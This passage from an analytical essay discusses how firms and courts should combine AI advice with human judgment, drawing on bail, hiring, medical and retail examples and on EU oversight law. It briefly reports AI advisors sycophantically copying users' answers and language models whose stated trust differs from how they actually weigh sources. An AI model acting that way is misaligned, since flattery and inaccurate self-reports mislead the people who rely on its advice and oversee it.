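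GPT-4 seems to have punished human and model errors about equally. In Feng and colleagues' regression, each extra unit of error lowered the weight GPT-4 gave the human source by 0.29 points and the model source by 0.30, although they also conclude that it punished human errors more severely.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a much larger bias. They showed eight language models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the outcomes, and asked the models to bet on one of the two. One source, picked at random, was 90 per cent accurate and the other 50 per cent, so a model that looked only at the record would have bet on each about half the time. The models bet on the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time when the task was predicting reoffending or students' performance.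 On heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 53 per cent of the time and the cardiologist 35 per cent, and made no choice in the remaining cases.

Yet when Bo and colleagues asked the same models how much they trusted each source, the models rated human experts higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100 depending on the model. GPT-4's trust scores were also a poor guide to the weights it used. A retailer therefore can't find out how much weight its AI advisor gives to buyers' judgment by asking it. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the retailer needs to test the one it has.

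*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) suggests a way to test how an AI advisor weighs local knowledge. It gives a model two prompts about a company's earnings that differ only in what an outside research group expects, and measures how far the model's forecast moves. A retailer could run the same test with prompts that differ only in a buyer's estimate, then attribute the estimates to an algorithm and see whether the forecast moves by a different amount.

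### Giving way to the user

The opposite fault is sycophancy, which means giving way to whatever the user says. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when doctors went first, it could see their answers. Its list then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with one of 29 when the AI went first. The researchers call this anchoring. A copied diagnosis can be correct, but a doctor who sees her own list come back may take it for confirmation.

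The retailer can prevent this by having the system make its forecast and store the result before it sees the buyer's answer. The advisor can then show two figures, one without her news and one with it, and explain the difference. The retailer can also test the advisor by repeating a claim more forcefully without adding evidence. If "I'm absolutely certain the garages will order" moves the forecast further than "the garages will order", the advisor is responding to her tone. That might be justified if her certainty has been a good guide, but the retailer should check her record first.

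### Treating a claim as evidence

The advisor should weigh a buyer's claim as it would any other evidence, starting by asking how she knows. A signed contract is better evidence than a supplier's word, which is better than a general feeling that demand for brakes is picking up. But a feeling can still deserve some weight. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recommend judging an intuition by how predictable the setting is and how much chance the person has had to learn from it. A buyer who sees within weeks whether each tip came true has had that chance, unlike someone who predicts the car market ten years ahead.

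The advisor should then use the log of past overrides to check how often similar claims have proved right. People judge this fairly well without a log, at least in simple experiments. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which business students received rumours along with a series of figures to forecast. They used the correct rumours and soon spotted the false ones, though after a run of false rumours they discounted correct ones for a while. Using the log would avoid this overreaction. The log can also help the buyer herself, since *Forecasting* reports a study in which people adjusted forecasts better when they could see what had happened in similar circumstances.

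The more uncertain the system's forecast, the more the buyer's claim should move it. For an established part, the system is typically off by 10 units and the buyer by 20. If their errors are unrelated, her estimate of 140 deserves a weight of 0.2, which moves the system's forecast from 100 to 108. For a new part, where the system is typically off by 30 and the buyer still by 20, the same estimate deserves a weight of 0.69, which moves the forecast to 128. An advisor that gave her the same weight for both parts would repeat the mistake people made in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

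Suppose a buyer is planning next month's order, and the system has forecast sales of 40 brake parts and stored the figure. Before showing her the forecast, the advisor asks, "Do you know anything about this part that isn't in our data on sales, prices and car registrations?" She replies that a supplier expects a garage chain to start fitting it next month. The advisor asks how the supplier knows and whether there is anything in writing. She writes that he already sells to the chain but there is no contract yet. The advisor then asks how many more she would expect to sell in a month if the chain does start. She thinks about 60.

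The advisor then shows her the forecast. "Without your news, we would expect to sell 40. Ten of the last 20 tips like this came true, so adding half of the 60 extra sales you expect gives 70, which is enough to keep the part. But sales will probably be close to either 40 or 100. Could you ask the supplier whether he would take back unsold parts? If he would, we suggest ordering 100; if not, we suggest ordering 40 and reordering when the chain signs. Is there anything else this forecast has missed?"

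Asking the supplier to promise to take back unsold parts means the retailer doesn't have to judge over the phone whether he is sincere. If he believes his own news, the promise should cost him little. If he refuses, he may just have a policy against returns, but the retailer has lost nothing by asking.

### What people can't or won't say

Some local knowledge is tacit, so even good questions won't draw out everything. If the advisor keeps asking a buyer to justify her estimate, she may invent a reason. It would be better to record the estimate as a hunch and weight it by how accurate her earlier hunches have been.

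Some people also gain by misreporting. *Forecasting* mentions political interference as a likely source of harmful adjustments. The supplier wants an order, and the buyer may want to keep the supplier happy or protect a product range she built up. If the advisor learns that her claims are usually double the true figure and halves them, she can double them again to compensate. Specific claims are harder to inflate without getting caught. A claim like "demand looks very strong" is too vague to check, but by April the advisor can find out whether "the chain has 80 garages and starts on 1 March" was true.

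The retailer could also pay buyers for accuracy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes, so a bonus based on it rewards honesty. Suppose the bonus is $100 minus $100 times the squared error. A buyer who thinks a part has a 0.3 chance of selling, but says 0.6 to keep it in stock, lowers her expected bonus by $9. That might deter careless exaggeration, but it won't deter a buyer whose annual bonus depends on a discount from the part's supplier. The retailer also can't score her forecast for a part it drops.

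## Who should have the last word when person and model disagree?

After the buyer and the AI advisor have exchanged information, the system may still recommend dropping a brake part that she wants to keep. The retailer needs a rule for who decides in such cases, and that rule will also change how she behaves.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose again that over 100 decisions the system is right 80 times and the buyer 70 times. They disagree in 30 cases, and she is right in 10 of those. The table compares five arrangements, using a few more invented numbers explained below it.

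| Arrangement | Right decisions per 100 | Does best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides | 80 | People seldom have news, or nobody can tell who does | Rare facts go unheard |
| The buyer decides | 70 | Most of her overrides are right | Her time on every case |
| A supervisor must approve overrides | 82 | Somebody can check the reasons | 30 reviews |
| Only buyers with a good record may override | 81 | Skill differs between people and lasts | Keeping a log and waiting for it to fill |
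| The buyer decides on new parts, the system on the rest | 85 | The data shows where people do better | Choosing the boundary and rechecking it |

The supervisor approves 8 of the buyer's 10 good overrides and 6 of her 20 bad ones, which raises the number of right decisions from the system's 80 to 82. Because bad overrides are twice as common as good ones, this arrangement improves on the system alone only if the supervisor is more than twice as likely to approve a good override as a bad one. Gaining those two decisions takes 30 reviews, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if each extra right decision is worth more than the effort of 15 reviews.

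The row on good records is based on ten buyers, nine like the one already described and a tenth who is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The ten would average 81 right decisions if only the tenth could override the system, compared with 72 if all of them did so whenever they disagreed with it. The bail courts looked rather like this, with about one judge in ten beating the model. The retailer would need about 55 of the tenth buyer's disagreements for a good chance of confirming her skill. She can write down her forecasts while the system decides, so the retailer can identify her without letting every buyer override it.

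In the last row, 20 of the 100 parts are new. The buyer gets 16 of these right and the system gets 11, while the system is right much more often on established parts. Dividing the cases this way costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't help with an established part that a garage chain is about to start fitting. The retailer could also divide the stages, with the buyer supplying her news and the system working out the order, as in the more successful of the two car-parts trials. Or it could combine arrangements, for instance by letting the system decide on established parts unless the buyer has a signed contract.

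These calculations assume that people make the same judgements under every arrangement, but in practice people judge differently depending on who will get the blame or the credit.

### The safety of following advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who pays a personal price for going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. Take a judge who thinks that releasing someone who then offends is three times as bad as detaining someone who would have behaved. That judge should release anyone whose risk is at most

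1 / (1 + 3) = 25 per cent.

Suppose a model recommends detention, and the judge expects extra blame, worth another 2, if a defendant released against its advice offends. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17 per cent. The judge will then detain a defendant whose risk is 20 per cent given both the model's information and everything learned in court. Fear of blame stops the judge from acting on relevant private information, even though the judge has the authority to do so.

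McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. If people are afraid to overrule a particular recommendation, the model should give it less often. The model can also return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. This withholds some information, but it leaves the judge free to use information the model lacks, and the model's information is least useful in close cases.

Kentucky provided a test of whether recommendations influence decisions in this way. After a short phone call with a court officer, judges there decide whether a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500. By early 2011, judges could already hear whether a formula rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same formula but recommended release without money bail for everyone rated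 low or moderate.

An algorithm's recommendation can influence judges separately from its prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a law that recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Such releases rose by 15 percentage points in this group, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk rating, which some judges had probably ignored, so this could explain part of the rise. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law, and estimated how often judges had already been using the ratings. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near that line by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

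The most telling evidence comes from the easiest cases, people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, even though judges hardly needed a formula to see that these people were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that the law protected judges, since the legislature would now take some of the blame for a bad release. In the example above, if sharing the blame reduced the judge's penalty for a bad release from 3 to 2, the threshold would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. This explanation fits the results well, although some judges may simply have thought they should do what the legislature asked.

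Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. A retailer that requires reasons for overrides should expect a similar result if it accepts any reason without checking it. The reasons would still be useful in the log, but requiring them would stop very few bad overrides.

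### The same default in different courtrooms

Albright (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, found that the Kentucky recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had fared about equally at the same level of risk. Black defendants were more likely to have high scores, so if judges had always followed the recommendation, they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

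The Intercept (2020) reports one explanation from the researcher Megan Stevenson, that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. Albright's data mostly support a different explanation, that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everybody. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, about three-quarters of the difference between the groups disappeared, and what remained could have been chance. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less.

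Under either explanation, Black defendants benefited less from the same advice, but the remedies differ. Training judges to read the labels consistently would address the cause Stevenson proposes. It would do little in a county where judges ignore the recommendation for all defendants, and a court would find such a county only by comparing override rates between judges.

### Overruling the model to look skilled

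Fear of blame makes people follow a model too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) argues that concern for their reputation can make them follow it too rarely. The paper assumes that skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and unskilled workers predict worse. The firm wants unskilled workers to copy the algorithm. But if they all did, only skilled workers would disagree with it, so an unskilled worker could look skilled by disagreeing. As a result, unskilled workers sometimes overrule the algorithm even though they know they are probably wrong.

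Suppose skilled workers are right 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm 80 per cent and unskilled workers 60 per cent, and that half the staff are skilled. If skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled workers always followed the algorithm, the staff would average 85 per cent. If unskilled workers instead overruled the algorithm in half the cases where they disagreed with it, their accuracy would fall to 70 per cent and the staff average to 80 per cent. The firm would then do no better than if it used the algorithm alone, even though half its staff are more accurate than the algorithm.

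The evidence for this theory is indirect. Weitzner cites a study in which patients thought less of doctors who used computerised advice, and notes that the bail judges' many poor overrides fit the theory. Plain misjudgement could also explain those overrides, and seems the more likely cause among judges who reacted to shocking but unrelated cases.

A buyer can feel pressure both to follow the system and to overrule it. Following it is safest if her manager notices only disasters, but she has a reason to overrule it if her manager has begun to doubt that buyers are needed. Workers in Weitzner's model report honestly when there is no algorithm to compare them with. This suggests that the retailer could record her forecast before she sees the system's and judge her on that, so that she would gain nothing by disagreeing just to seem useful.

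### Recruiters who stopped looking

A person with the last word also has to stay attentive, and a good model gives them less reason to. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Suppose checking a case always gives the right answer, but the effort cancels out a tenth of that answer's value. A sensible person then checks only when the AI's chance of error is above 10 per cent. If the AI is 95 per cent likely to be right, they accept its answer and are wrong one time in 20. A better AI gives more answers that fall below the 10 per cent threshold, so the person is less likely to check the ones it still gets wrong.

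To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick people with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

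Recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one. But recruiters with the 85 per cent accurate AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the 75 per cent accurate AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, not on the count of right and wrong choices. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. They were more willing to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was poor but hurt when it was perfect.

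Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from people by giving them a worse AI. That might be right for the task he studied, but he doesn't compare this with letting the better AI decide alone. A firm that wants people to stay alert could instead reward them for catching errors, or occasionally include cases with known mistakes. Similarly, a supervisor who has approved 50 sound overrides in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

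### What the law asks of overseers

Many laws rely on a person being able to check a model. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 official policies that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. Others go further, with Canada requiring a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requiring "meaningful human review" of serious decisions that rely on facial recognition.

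Green objects to policies that rely on people to oversee government models, because most research finds people unable to do that job. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and seldom notice a model's biases. Requiring oversight also does harm, because a government can justify adopting a poor tool by saying that a person checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who used it. Green would require agencies to show in advance that a model suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to seek the public's approval.

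One reply is that "people cannot oversee models" is too sweeping. The Allegheny County staff and the better bail judges did correct some of their models' mistakes, helped by other records or by knowing which facts mattered. A law could require those conditions instead of only requiring that a person be present. One can also defend oversight as a backstop against gross failures, such as a broken database, even if it makes ordinary decisions slightly worse. But that defence works only if somebody measures both effects. Green seems right on this point, because there is no more reason to trust an untested overseer than an untested model. Green's own remedy of public approval also has a drawback, since it takes time and the delay can keep good tools out of use as well as bad ones.

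Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements address part of Green's complaint. But awareness of automation bias does not eliminate it, and neither article requires an organisation to show that its overseers improve decisions.

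As of December 2026, neither of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them. The table shows the new dates.

| Kind of high-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

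Some related rules apply now, including Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018, and the AI Act's bans on certain practices. The AI Act also imposes a duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the July amendments weakened from a duty to ensure that they know enough. A system that decides which brake parts to stock is not high-risk, so the retailer can choose who has the last word.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

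People still have to decide how to act on a prediction. Kentucky's formula ranked defendants by risk, but the legislature chose the cutoff for recommending release, setting it just below a score of 14. According to Albright, a cutoff of 4 would have matched how often judges were already releasing people without money bail. The same predictions could have been used with either cutoff. A judge who thinks the legislature undervalues public safety or liberty can therefore accept the predictions and still disagree with the recommendation.

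That is a good reason for people to choose the aims, but not necessarily the person handling the case. An elected legislature may have a better claim to set the line than a judge on the phone, as may a retailer's owners than its buyer. The person handling the case has the strongest claim when it involves an aim nobody considered when setting the line, such as keeping a part in stock because the local ambulance service depends on it.

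Accountability is another reason to give a person the last word. Voters can remove a judge, and an employer can ask a buyer to explain herself, but reprimanding a formula has no effect. This argument supports giving the person real power over the outcome, not just having them sign off on it. If a caseworker has five minutes per file and gets into trouble for every override, the people who set those conditions should answer for the results. Otherwise, as Green warns, the caseworker is there mainly to take the blame.

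People may also have a claim to be heard by someone who can change the decision. Green notes that those affected by automated decisions often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them, and that many people find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. Hearing people can also make decisions more accurate. The Intercept reports that Kentucky's assessment counted the lack of a permanent address against defendants. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, said its homeless clients did return to court, because the charity helped them. A defendant could tell a judge about that help, which the assessment did not record.

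People can have a right to be heard without a person deciding every case. If a model makes 1,000 decisions and 5 per cent of people appeal, an agency needs to hold 50 hearings. The GDPR works partly like this. Where its exceptions allow automated decisions based on a contract or on consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. But the people who appeal are not always the ones who received a wrong decision. Somebody who works two jobs or speaks little of the language may accept a bad decision that someone with more time or better language skills would get reversed.

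### When discretion is unfair

The main reply to all these arguments is that discretion can be unjust in itself. If two people with the same record and score appear before different judges and only one is released, the other has a fair complaint, even if each judge listened carefully. In Kentucky, the recommendation was the same for everyone, but human discretion produced a racial gap almost three times as large as the scores alone would have.

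But treating people identically can also be unfair if the rule omits something that matters. A homeless defendant whom a charity will bring to court gets the same score as one who has nobody to help him. Green calls this an old dilemma for officials such as judges and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances. There is no formula for how much consistency to give up for flexibility.

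Some of the conflict is avoidable, though. If a charity's promise of help is a good reason to release one defendant, it is a good reason to release others in the same position. A court that records its reasons for overrides can turn the sound ones into questions that officers ask every defendant. Judges' discretion would then help the court find what the rule had missed, and fewer people would depend on getting a judge who happened to ask. Some reasons will be too rare or too specific to turn into a question, and defendants with those reasons will still depend on which judge they get.

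### Will people still know enough to overrule?

An arrangement that works now may weaken the human knowledge it depends on. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory that AI which supplies answers discourages people from learning for themselves applies directly to overrides. The recruiters' loss of effort offers only limited support, because it occurred within a single task and shows inattention rather than lost ability. The newer child-welfare hotline workers who stuck closely to the scores may never have learned to depart from them, or they may have been sensibly cautious about their own judgement.

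Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found evidence that doctors may lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Patients weren't randomly assigned and may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is a reason for concern but not a firm estimate of lost skill.

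Doctors can regain their skill at reading images by practising, but a buyer's local knowledge depends on other people. Suppose a fifth of her contacts at suppliers change jobs each year. If the system makes all the decisions and she stops replacing those contacts, she will have about half of them left after three years. She will hear less news, and more of her overrides will be wrong. A retailer that looked at her record then would conclude that she never had much to add, even though giving the system all the decisions had caused the decline.

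The retailer can slow this down by asking her to forecast demand for some parts before she sees the system's forecast, even if the system still decides. That takes only her time. Letting her decide 5 of every 100 cases would have a larger downside, about one fewer right decision in every 200 cases if she and the system are as accurate as usual. Either could be worthwhile if the system's forecasts will continue to depend on news that only she can get. If suppliers become willing to tell an AI agent what they now tell her, the retailer will have much less reason to keep her in practice.
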